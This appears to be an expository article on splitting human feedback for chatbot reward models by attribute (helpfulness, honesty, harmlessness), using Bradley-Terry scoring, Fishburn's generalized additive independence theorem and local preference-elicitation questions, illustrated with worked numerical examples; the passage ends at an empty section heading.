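# Splitting human feedback on AI responses by attribute: generalized additive independence, local comparisons and attribute interactions

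## Reward models, human comparisons and attributes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to score a chatbot's responses. Developers use the scores to adjust the language model behind the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring responses more often. Most of the judgements are choices between two responses to the same prompt. The rater usually has to weigh several attributes at once. For example, one response may be more useful while the other is more truthful or safer.

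Decision theorists, who study preference and choice mathematically, worked on this kind of problem long before chatbots existed. If a person's overall preferences meet a condition called generalized additive independence (GAI), an analyst can reconstruct them mostly from questions about a few attributes at a time. If raters' preferences over chatbot responses meet this condition, or come close, developers could ask raters narrower questions and still learn what they prefer overall.

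### Training on pairs of responses

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert describes RLHF as the stage that handles preferences that are hard to quantify.

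The reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model, to which developers add an output layer that produces a single number. The model processes the prompt and the response as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output at the last token is the score. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y^w$ that won the comparison and the response $y^l$ that lost. Human raters usually pick the winner, though a carefully prompted language model can do some or all of the labelling.

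Scores and choices still need a link. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default for this purpose. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference between their scores. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

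If A scores 2 points more than B, the odds that a rater prefers A are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, compares this rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

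Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For one pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big),$$

and the training procedure averages it over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose A, as the model expected, and 2.13 if the rater chose B. The pressure on the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Surprising choices therefore move the scores much more than expected ones. Statisticians will recognise the procedure: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

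Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Scores of 5 and 3, for example, predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 103. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of utility. The proper checks are how well the model predicts choices outside its training data, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and how a language model behaves after being trained with it.

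*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limitations of the Bradley-Terry model: it does not allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it ignores which other responses were available. Some of these are easy to fix. The 2017 work on clips of behaviour let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, and it allowed for a constant rate of human error however large the difference in reward. "Scalar collapse", also on the list, is harder to fix. The model reduces all the qualities of a response to one number, and the training data contain only the winner of each pair, so nobody can tell from a single choice whether A won because it was more accurate or more polite.

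### Describing a response by attributes

An attribute is one respect in which a response can be better or worse, and its possible values are its levels. Work on chatbots usually uses the attributes helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set these three aims for an assistant at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An outcome describes a response by its level on every attribute, such as "helpfulness medium, honesty high, harmlessness high". If each attribute has a low, a medium and a high level, three attributes allow 27 outcomes and ten allow 59,049.

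The attributes can conflict. Bai and colleagues collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. This is probably because the harmlessness data came from raters who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. In such conversations, the more helpful response tends to be more harmful. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to reward help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in dangerous ones, and larger models handled the mixture better than smaller ones.

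Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report less encouraging results in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, and the mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Of the test items that at least one specialised model got right, the mixed models got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is harsh, because whenever two specialised models disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, so the pair is counted. The models also came from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small models, so the result fits with the earlier finding that size helps. It is still a reason to ask whether pooling overall verdicts is the best way to teach a model about several attributes.

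### Utility as a sum over attributes

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that differences between the numbers express strength of preference. Decision theorists traditionally measure that strength with gambles. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and of the worst at 0. The utility of an outcome is then the probability $p$ at which a person says they are indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

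Reward models infer strength of preference from how often people choose one response over another, an approach that also has a precedent in decision theory. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968), a survey of the field, describes theories in which the more one option's utility exceeds another's, the more likely people are to choose it. The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption and uses a specific curve to convert utility differences into probabilities, so its scores can serve as estimates of utility. They may or may not agree with utilities measured from choices between gambles, which is an empirical question. The two scales could rank every outcome in the same order but space them differently, and a utility that is a sum over attributes on one scale may not be a sum on the other.

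The simplest structure that a utility can have is additive. Each attribute contributes its own term, and the utility of an outcome with levels $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

$$u(a_1,\dots,a_n) = u_1(a_1) + u_2(a_2) + \dots + u_n(a_n).$$

Invented numbers for the three attributes might look like this:

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Honesty | 0 | 2 | 4 |
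| Harmlessness | 0 | 3 | 5 |

A response with high helpfulness, medium honesty and high harmlessness has utility 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. If its honesty drops to low, its utility falls by 2, and under the Bradley-Terry model people would choose the more honest version 88% of the time. Because utility is additive, this figure is the same for any levels of helpfulness and harmlessness that the two responses share. The additive form also requires only nine numbers, compared with 27 for a table of all outcomes.

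Fishburn remarks that anyone who has weighed pros and cons has used a version of additive utility. He also calls additivity a simplifying assumption that common sense does not justify in every situation, and that an analyst should test in the case at hand. It can fail in the bank robbery example, because more detail improves an answer about a recipe but makes a robbery plan worse. The value of a change in helpfulness then depends on the level of harmlessness, which decision theorists call an interaction. An additive utility cannot represent this interaction, because it always adds the same 3 points when helpfulness moves from low to high.

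GAI relaxes the additive form by letting utility be a sum of terms over groups of attributes, which may overlap. Helpfulness and harmlessness could share one term and honesty could have its own:

$$u = u_1(\text{helpfulness}, \text{harmlessness}) + u_2(\text{honesty}).$$

This requires twelve numbers (nine for the pair and three for honesty) and can represent the interaction within the pair. Each group of attributes is called a factor, and its term in the sum is called a subutility.

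This theory concerns one person's preferences, whereas a reward model pools the judgements of many people. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) cites earlier proofs that when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features of the response, even optimal training can give response B a higher score than A although every rater chose A over B. An additive utility is linear in this sense, with a weight for each attribute level. Evidence that each rater's preferences are additive is therefore not enough to show that an additive reward model represents the group faithfully.

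### Smaller questions for raters

In a global comparison, a rater chooses between outcomes described on every attribute. In a local comparison, the rater considers only the attributes of one factor. Any other attributes that share a factor with them are held at fixed reference levels, and all else is equal. In the example just given, a local comparison might be between a thorough answer with some risk of harm and a less thorough one with none, where the rater is told that both are equally honest.

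Braziunas and Boutilier favour local questions because, they argue, people cannot compare full outcomes that have more than a handful of attributes. The same concern applies to chatbots, since an ordinary RLHF rater compares two whole texts that may differ in every respect. This raises the questions of whether asking about subsets of attributes would train a reward model with less rater effort, and whether raters' judgements meet the condition that makes such questions valid. If they do not, reducing rater effort would be less useful, because the answers could add up to a utility function that represents nobody's preferences.

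### Reading attributes and weighing them

A reward model for text has two things to learn. It must work out from the words of a response how helpful, honest and harmless the response is, and it must learn how people trade those levels off. If $a(x,y)$ stands for the attribute levels of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = u\big(a(x,y)\big),$$

where $a$ does the reading and $u$ the weighing. The literature on eliciting utilities takes $a$ as given. Braziunas and Boutilier tried out their method on a simulated car-rental problem, in which an outcome is simply a list of values for 26 attributes of a car. Nobody has to infer those values from a paragraph of prose. The honesty of a chatbot's answer, by contrast, may take a rater half an hour and a library to establish.

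A reward model can misread a response's attributes or weigh them wrongly. One model might classify an invented citation as real, while another might detect the invention but give honesty too little weight. Both would score the response too high, and the score alone would not show a developer which fault had occurred. The first model needs more texts whose citations somebody has checked, while the second needs more information about trade-offs, which people can provide by comparing two hypothetical outcomes without reading any text. Any direct saving from GAI is in learning how to weigh attributes, so labelled texts are still needed for learning to identify them.

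Each choice recorded in ordinary RLHF data reflects both what the rater noticed in the texts and how much the rater cared about it, and raters can differ in either respect. Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so two raters who disagreed about a response may have shared the same priorities but understood the words differently. One way to separate the two influences is to use a reward model that scores helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests as a remedy for scalar collapse. A further rule then has to combine these scores into one reward.

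### Where the idea comes from

The condition goes back to Fishburn (1967), who called it "interdependent value additivity" in *Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory*. Its present name comes from Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, first presented in 1995. They had not seen the condition defined explicitly before, and they used a later theorem of Fishburn's to prove that it yields a sum over groups. Subsequent authors credit the condition itself to Fishburn. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, which dates from 2004, observed that the idea had attracted few contributions since the sixties, and supplied a questionnaire for any utility of this form. Their questions involved fully specified outcomes. In 2005, Braziunas and Boutilier replaced nearly all of these questions with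 local ones. In 2007 they added new types of question in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), which looks for decisions that limit the worst possible loss while part of the utility is still unknown.

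## When a utility splits into a sum over groups of attributes

Many procedures for rating people or products score several criteria separately and add up the scores. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most such procedures are valid only if the criteria are independent, and that they often rely on this implicitly. "Independence" has several meanings, but here it concerns how a person values combinations of levels of the criteria.

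Suppose that helpfulness (h), honesty (t, for truthfulness) and harmlessness (s, for safety) each have two levels, 0 for bad and 1 for good. Three digits then describe an outcome, always in the order h, t, s, so 101 is a helpful, dishonest and harmless response. One rater has these invented utilities:

| | Dishonest, harmful | Honest, harmful | Dishonest, harmless | Honest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
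| Unhelpful (h = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Helpful (h = 1) | −4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Gain from helpfulness | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The rater always prefers more honesty and more harmlessness, but cares about them more when the response is helpful. Honesty adds 1 to the utility of an unhelpful response and 4 to that of a helpful one, while harmlessness adds 2 and 5 respectively. Making a response helpful improves it only if it is both honest and harmless. This is plausible because a detailed and persuasive lie can do more damage than a vague one.

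### Lotteries with equal marginals

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a rater values it at its expected utility. A chatbot whose answer to the same prompt varies is a lottery. The marginal of an attribute is the probability of each of its levels, ignoring all other attributes.

Additive independence holds if the rater is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same marginal distribution. Bacchus and Grove explain that the rater then cares how often each attribute is good but not whether good levels tend to occur together.

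The rater in the example does care, and wants the honest responses to be the helpful ones. An even lottery over 111 and 001 gives a helpful response half the time, an honest one half the time and a harmless one always. So does an even lottery over 101 and 011. But the first is worth (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and the second (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so additive independence fails.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives a similar example about income over two years. One gamble pays \$5,000 in both years or \$100,000 in both, with equal probability. The other pays \$5,000 in one year and \$100,000 in the other, with either order equally likely. The marginals are equal, but Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble because it rules out two poor years in a row. He adds that the condition may be more reasonable when the attributes are different in kind. Helpfulness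 and honesty are different in kind, but the earlier example shows that they can still interact.

GAI applies the same test to groups of attributes, called factors. It holds for a given list of factors if the rater is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal on every factor, meaning that they give each combination of levels of the factor's attributes the same probability. If the factors are {h,t} and {h,s}, the two lotteries above are no longer a counterexample, because their marginals on {h,t} differ. The first produces a helpful and honest response half the time and the second never does.

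A fair test needs lotteries that have the same distribution over each factor. An even lottery over 111 and 100 and an even lottery over 110 and 101 both always give a helpful response, which is honest half the time and harmless half the time. They differ only in whether honesty and harmlessness occur together. Their values, (5 − 4)/2 and (0 + 1)/2, are both 0.5. The matching lotteries over unhelpful responses are both worth 1.5. Because each attribute has only two levels, these two equalities establish GAI for the two factors.

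### Fishburn's theorem and formula

Fishburn's representation theorem connects this indifference to a sum. Let the factors be $I_1,\dots,I_m$, which may overlap and together include every attribute, and let $x_{I_j}$ be the part of outcome $x$ that concerns factor $I_j$. GAI holds if and only if there are subutilities $u_1,\dots,u_m$ such that

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + u_2(x_{I_2}) + \dots + u_m(x_{I_m}).$$

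Additive independence is the special case in which every factor is a single attribute.

One direction of the theorem is easy. If utility is a sum of subutilities, one for each factor, expected utility is the sum of their expectations, and each expectation depends only on the lottery's marginal on that factor. So two lotteries with the same marginal on every factor have the same expected utility.

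The other direction starts from a reference outcome $x^0$, which can be any outcome. Write $x[I]$ for the outcome that has the levels of $x$ on the attributes in $I$ and the reference levels on all others. With two factors, an even lottery over $x$ and $x[I_1 \cap I_2]$ has the same factor marginals as an even lottery over $x[I_1]$ and $x[I_2]$. Under GAI the rater is indifferent between them, so

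$$u(x) = u(x[I_1]) + u(x[I_2]) - u(x[I_1 \cap I_2]).$$

Take 111 as the reference outcome and 100 as $x$. Keeping h and t from 100 and resetting s gives 101. Keeping h and s gives 110, and keeping only h, the shared attribute, gives 111. The formula yields

$$u(100) = u(101) + u(110) - u(111) = 1 + 0 - 5 = -4,$$

which matches the table. The same steps give $u(000) = 2 + 1 - 3 = 0$. Six of the eight utilities therefore determine the other two.

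For any number of factors, the formula is

$$u(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (-1)^{j+1} \sum_{1 \le i_1 < \dots < i_j \le m} u\big(x[I_{i_1} \cap \dots \cap I_{i_j}]\big).$$

This is inclusion-exclusion, the rule for counting the members of overlapping sets. It adds the utilities for the single factors, subtracts those for the overlaps of two factors, adds back those for the overlaps of three, and so on.

Fishburn proves it with two lotteries that each give equal probability to $2^{m-1}$ outcomes, some of which may coincide. For the three factors {h,t}, {h,s} and {t,s}, with 000 as $x$, one lottery gives a quarter chance each of 000, 011, 101 and 110. The other gives a quarter chance each of 001, 010, 100 and 111. Every pair of attributes has the same marginal distribution in both lotteries. For the rater in the example, both have an expected utility of 1. The two values must be equal because a utility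 that is a sum over two pairs is also a sum over all three.

A sum over the three pairs of attributes lets any two attributes interact but cannot represent an effect that requires all three. Suppose the rater gave a bonus of 4 to a response that is good in every respect, raising $u(111)$ from 5 to 9. The second lottery would then be worth 2 and the first still 1, so no sum over pairs could represent the utilities. A single factor containing all the attributes can represent any utilities, but only because it is the full table of outcomes.

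The theorem assumes that every combination of levels is possible. This may be false for chatbot responses, since a flat refusal to give a recipe, for instance, can hardly be a helpful recipe. Fishburn shows that when some combinations are missing, indifference between 50-50 lotteries is no longer enough in general to establish additivity. The rater must be indifferent between all lotteries with equal marginals, including those with unequal probabilities.

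### Drawing the structure as a graph

Bacchus and Grove represent a related condition, conditional additive independence, as a graph with one node for each attribute. A line joins two attributes if the rater cares about the correlation between them even when all the other attributes are fixed. In the example, lines join helpfulness to both honesty and harmlessness, but no line joins honesty to harmlessness. Every path between those two runs through helpfulness, so they are additively independent once helpfulness is fixed.

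Such a graph exists for every utility function. Its factors are the largest groups of attributes in which lines join every pair, here {h,t} and {h,s}. The graph misses some structure that GAI captures. If utility is a sum over all three pairs, lines generally join all three attributes, and the only factor the graph shows is the whole set. Bacchus and Grove nevertheless thought it probably unreasonable to look for GAI directly, and expected the conditional version to remain important because it is easier to judge. A rater can consider whether, among equally helpful responses, it matters if the honest ones are also the harmless ones. Considering all pairs of lotteries that agree on a list of overlapping groups is much harder.

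### Why a subutility has no meaning on its own

The theorem guarantees that subutilities exist but not that they are unique. Fishburn's construction, again with 111 as the reference outcome, sets $u_1(h,t) = u(h,t,1)$ and $u_2(h,s) = u(h,1,s) - u(h,1,1)$. A second pair of subutilities comes from subtracting 3 from $u_1$ whenever the response is helpful and adding 3 to $u_2$ in the same cases:

| Helpfulness, then the factor's other attribute | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | New $u_1$ | New $u_2$ |
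|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Both pairs reproduce all eight utilities. For outcome 110, the original terms are 5 and −5 and the new ones are 2 and −2, so both pairs sum to 0. But the original $u_1$ is higher for a helpful and honest response (5) than for an unhelpful and honest one (3), while the new $u_1$ is lower (2 against 3).

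The rater has a ranking of these two combinations only once harmlessness is fixed, so neither order is the rater's real ranking. The rater prefers the helpful response by 5 to 3 if both are harmless, but the unhelpful one by 1 to 0 if both are harmful.

In general, any function $f$ of the shared attribute can move from one term to the other:

$$u_1(h,t) + u_2(h,s) = \big[u_1(h,t) + f(h)\big] + \big[u_2(h,s) - f(h)\big].$$

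Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as utility that can "flow" between factors through the attributes they share. An exercise in Fishburn's book is to show that when the factors form a chain, each sharing one attribute with the next, such transfers are the only way to change the factors' utilities without changing the total. The example is such a chain, with helpfulness as the shared attribute.

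Some comparisons stay the same under every transfer. In both versions of $u_1$, honesty adds 4 when helpfulness is fixed at 1, and it adds 1 when helpfulness is fixed at 0. A whole subutility also has a meaning once the attributes in its conditioning set are fixed. For {h,t} the conditioning set is {s}, and if harmlessness is fixed at 1, the original $u_1$ is the utility of the outcome. Questions about one factor therefore have to specify the levels of its neighbours.

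The same caution applies to a reward model with one output for each factor. Two such models could give every response the same total score and still rank two responses differently on "helpfulness and honesty". A developer could learn about the raters only from the total score and from differences in a factor's score between responses that have the same value of the shared attribute.

Additive terms share no attributes, so only constants can move between them. Fishburn shows that, for preferences over lotteries, the terms are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. We can therefore say that honesty matters twice as much as politeness over a given range of levels, a comparison that would be meaningless for two overlapping subutilities.

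### Other conditions called independence

Several conditions have similar names but different requirements. In the table, a "group" may be a single attribute.

| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence of a group | The ranking of levels within the group is the same whatever the levels outside it | Holds for {t}, {s} and {t,s}; fails for {h} |
| Utility independence of a group | The ranking of lotteries over the group is the same whatever the levels outside it | Holds for {t} and {s}; fails for {t,s} and {h} |
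| Additive independence | Indifference between lotteries with equal marginals on each attribute | Fails |
| GAI | Indifference between lotteries with equal marginals on each factor | Holds for {h,t} and {h,s} |
| Statistical independence | In a set of responses, the level of one attribute carries no information about the levels of the others | Depends on the responses, not on the utilities |

When people call an attribute good "all else being equal", they usually mean that it is preferentially independent. Preferential independence fails for Fishburn's diner, who prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak, so tonight's dinners can't be ranked without knowing tomorrow's. It also fails for helpfulness in the example about AI responses, because helpfulness improves an honest and harmless response but worsens all others.

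Keeney (1976) explains in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that utility independence implies preferential independence but not the reverse. A certain outcome is a lottery without uncertainty, so a condition on all lotteries also applies to certain outcomes. The pair {t,s} is preferentially independent but not utility independent. Whether or not the response is helpful, the rater ranks honest and harmless first, then only harmless, then only honest, then neither. But the rater's choice between a response that is certainly honest but harmful and a gamble with a 40% chance of one that is both honest and harmless and a 60% chance of one that is neither depends on helpfulness. For unhelpful responses the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 1.2 against 1, and for helpful responses it is worse, with −0.4 against 0.

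Additive independence is a stronger condition than utility independence. Bacchus and Grove describe a person whose utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. The person prefers more health at any level of wealth, and more wealth at any level of health, so each attribute is utility independent of the other. If all four combinations are equally likely, expected utility is 2. If the person has an equal chance of having both or neither, it is 2.5. The two lotteries have the same marginal probabilities for health and wealth but different expected utilities, so additive independence fails.

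GAI is not part of this sequence of conditions. Additive independence implies GAI, but GAI implies neither utility independence nor preferential independence, even for its own factors. In the example, {h,t} is a factor, but the ranking of its combinations changes with harmlessness. A rater therefore cannot always judge the attributes in a factor without considering the others.

Keeney proves, for attributes that vary continuously, that if two overlapping groups are each utility independent of all other attributes, then so are the attributes they share and the attributes that belong to only one of them. So if {h,t} and {h,s} were each utility independent, helpfulness alone would be too. Overlapping GAI factors don't imply this, and in the example helpfulness is not even preferentially independent.

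Unlike the other kinds of independence, statistical independence describes a collection of responses rather than anybody's preferences. Attributes can be strongly correlated and still be additively independent in preference. A table in *2534 Lecture 3* (Boutilier, 2014), a set of university lecture slides, shows this with two lotteries. Translated to chatbots, 60% of responses are honest and 30% are harmless in both lotteries. In the first, every harmless response is also honest. In the second, the two attributes are statistically independent, so 18% of responses are both honest and harmless. The rater in the example values both lotteries at 1.2 if all the responses are unhelpful and at −0.1 if all are helpful. With helpfulness fixed, correlation between honesty and harmlessness makes no difference to this rater.

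Conversely, if all eight outcomes were equally common, the attributes would be statistically independent, but the rater would still value honesty more in helpful responses. A correlation between attribute scores in a dataset is therefore not evidence of an interaction in preferences. But it can make an interaction harder to estimate, because raters see few responses in which one attribute is good and the other bad.

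The two subjects are easy to mix up partly because their mathematics is similar. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, study rankings that a utility of the form $f(x,z) + g(y,z)$ can represent, as in the example where $z$ is helpfulness. If we read the ranking as "at least as likely as" instead of "at least as good as", the same conditions describe beliefs in which $x$ and $y$ are statistically independent given $z$, because independent probabilities multiply and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

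### What rankings alone can show

That property of logarithms causes trouble when the only data are rankings. If $u$ represents a person's ranking of outcomes, so does any increasing function of $u$. For the person who cares about health and wealth, adding 1 to the utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0 gives 6, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers are products, in which health contributes a factor of 3 and wealth a factor of 2. Their logarithms are therefore sums, with $\log 3$ for health and $\log 2$ for wealth, so the interaction disappears even though the ranking stays the same.

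This person's ranking of outcomes fits both descriptions, but their choices between lotteries can show which is right. On the original scale they prefer lotteries in which health and wealth come together, while on the logarithmic scale they are indifferent to whether the two come together.

Choice probabilities can also do so. If the original numbers are Bradley-Terry scores, the person chooses being wealthy over not being wealthy 95% of the time when healthy and 73% of the time when ill. If the logarithms are the scores, the person makes that choice 67% of the time in both cases. This evidence depends on the assumed link between scores and choices, so any claim that two attributes interact should specify the scale. For a reward model, the natural scale is that of its scores, because reinforcement learning generally tries to raise the average score, and the average depends on the gaps between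 scores as well as their order.

*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), which dates from 1960, covers three situations that can determine such a scale. In the first, people choose between lotteries. In the second, the choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The third involves no chance and relies on independent attributes.

Some interactions remain under any increasing change of scale. In the example, 111 ranks above 011, but 110 ranks below 010. In a sum, helpfulness would be an improvement in both cases or in neither, and an increasing function can't change the rankings. A product in which harmful responses score zero can't be turned into a sum either, because helpfulness matters among harmless responses but makes no difference among harmful ones. Taking logarithms doesn't work here because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

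Violations of preferential independence are thus enough to rule out an additive utility on any scale. Their absence is not always enough to guarantee one. Fishburn gives a counterexample with two attributes, where $x_1$ can be 1, 2 or 3, $x_2$ can be 1, 3 or 5, and the person ranks outcomes by $x_1x_2 + x_1^{x_2}$. More of either attribute is always better. The person is indifferent between (2,1) and (1,3), which both score 4, and between (1,5) and (3,1), which both score 6. If utility were a sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$, then

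$$u_1(2)+u_2(1)=u_1(1)+u_2(3) \quad\text{and}\quad u_1(1)+u_2(5)=u_1(3)+u_2(1).$$

Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves $u_1(2)+u_2(5) = u_1(3)+u_2(3)$, so the person should be indifferent between (2,5) and (3,3). But (2,5) scores 42 and (3,3) scores 36, so no additive utility fits.

### Three or more attributes

With at least three attributes, there is a classical result that makes additivity easier to establish. Debreu's theorem, as Fishburn presents it, has these conditions:

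- The person can rank all outcomes consistently.
- Every attribute matters to the ranking.
- The attributes vary continuously, and so do the preferences.
- Every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest.

An additive utility then exists. Its terms are unique except for a common positive multiplier and added constants, so the ranking alone determines the relative sizes of differences. With only two attributes, the theorem requires a further condition beyond preferential independence to exclude cases like the one with 42 and 36.

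Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave an algebraic treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). It assumes solvability instead of continuity, which roughly means that a person can adjust one attribute finely enough to exactly offset a change in another. Wakker (1988) argues in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that the algebraic approach is preferable to Debreu's. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, not every attribute has to be solvable, but at least three must be if the only other assumption is preferential independence.

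A chatbot rating scale from 1 to 5 is too coarse for the exact offsets this theorem requires, so preferential independence alone doesn't guarantee additivity. For finite sets of levels, Fishburn describes an unlimited series of increasingly long conditions of the kind that the person with scores of 42 and 36 violates. No fixed number of them is enough for all finite cases. For a particular set of recorded rankings, one can write each ranking as an equation or inequality between sums and check whether any numbers satisfy them all. Real raters also make errors, so statistical tests are needed too.

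The theorem also does not show that the additive scale is the right one for lotteries. A person whose ranking meets all the theorem's conditions may still value gambles by the exponential of the sum. Because that exponential is a product, the person's preferences would violate additive independence.

Qin and Rommeswinkel extend the approach to the form $f(x,z)+g(y,z)$. This form requires more than an additive utility that represents the ranking of $x$ and $y$ at each fixed level of $z$. Suppose honesty $t$ and harmlessness $s$ are continuous, and utility is $t+s$ for unhelpful responses and $(t+s)^2$ for helpful ones. The sum $t+s$ represents the ranking within each group, but utility itself is additive only for unhelpful responses. Starting from $t+s=1$ in a helpful response, raising either attribute by 0.5 takes utility from 1 to 2.25, and raising both takes it to 4. In an unhelpful response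 with the same starting point, raising either attribute by 1.25 also takes utility from 1 to 2.25, but raising both takes it only to 3.5.

Their additional condition excludes such cases. If a change in $x$ at one level of $z$ matches a change in $x$ at another level, and the same is true of a change in $y$, then making both changes must also leave the two outcomes equally good. The utility $(f(x)+g(y))\,h(z)$ already has the required form, since it expands to $f(x)h(z)+g(y)h(z)$, but Qin and Rommeswinkel mistakenly use it to illustrate what goes wrong without the condition. The theorem requires honesty and harmlessness to be continuous, but one version allows helpfulness to have just two levels, provided that the utilities of helpful and unhelpful responses overlap.

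## Turning the independence condition into questions for raters

A subutility has no meaning on its own, so an analyst cannot simply ask a rater for its values. In 2005 Braziunas and Boutilier got round this problem by asking about outcomes that differ from a reference outcome in only one factor. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the factors.
2. Find each factor's conditioning set, which contains every attribute outside the factor that shares some factor with one of its members.
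3. Choose a reference outcome. Its levels are the reference levels.
4. Ask local questions about each factor, with its conditioning set at reference levels.
5. Ask global questions to find the utilities of each factor's anchors, which are the best and worst outcomes obtainable by varying that factor alone from the reference outcome.
6. Combine the answers into a utility for every outcome.

Braziunas and Boutilier take the factors as given, and they rank methods for finding them among the most important tasks for later work. The reference outcome is easier to choose because the theory allows any outcome. Analysts often use the worst one, but in 2007 Braziunas and Boutilier also suggested a familiar one, such as the option a person already has. For a chatbot, this could be a typical response from the current model.

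### Why a local answer holds for any levels of the other attributes

Suppose a question concerns factor $I$, whose attributes have the levels $x_I$. The conditioning set is at its reference levels $c^0$, and $y$ stands for the levels of all remaining attributes. Each term in the GAI sum either involves an attribute of $I$ or does not. Terms that do can only involve attributes in $I$ and its conditioning set, because that is how the conditioning set is defined. Utility therefore splits into two parts:

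$$u(x_I, c^0, y) = A(x_I, c^0) + B(c^0, y).$$

When a rater compares two combinations of levels within the factor, $B$ is the same on both sides and cancels. It also cancels from gambles. Suppose the rater is indifferent between $x_I$ for certain and a gamble that yields the factor's best combination $x_I^\top$ with probability $p$ and its worst combination $x_I^\bot$ otherwise. Then

$$A(x_I,c^0) + B = p\,\big[A(x_I^\top,c^0) + B\big] + (1-p)\big[A(x_I^\bot,c^0) + B\big],$$

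and because $p$ and $1-p$ add up to 1, each side contains exactly one $B$. The rater's $p$ is therefore the same for every $y$. The analyst can leave the remaining attributes unspecified, provided that the rater assumes they are equal throughout. Braziunas and Boutilier prove this for gambles. It holds for Bradley-Terry choices too, since their probabilities depend only on the difference between two values of $A$.

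The attributes in the conditioning set do not cancel, because they share terms with the factor. For an attribute with three levels, Gonzales and Perny ask what chance of getting the best level, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting the middle level for certain. The answer is 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on the level of a neighbouring attribute, even though the person always ranks the three levels in the same order.

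The effect is larger for the rater whose eight utilities appeared in the previous section. Among harmless responses, an unhelpful but honest one is worth as much to this rater as a 50–50 gamble between a helpful, honest response and a helpful, dishonest one. Among harmful responses, the unhelpful, honest one has utility 1, while the gamble's two outcomes have utilities 0 and −4, so no probability could make the rater indifferent. A question that didn't specify whether the responses were harmful would therefore have no single right answer.

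### Four types of question

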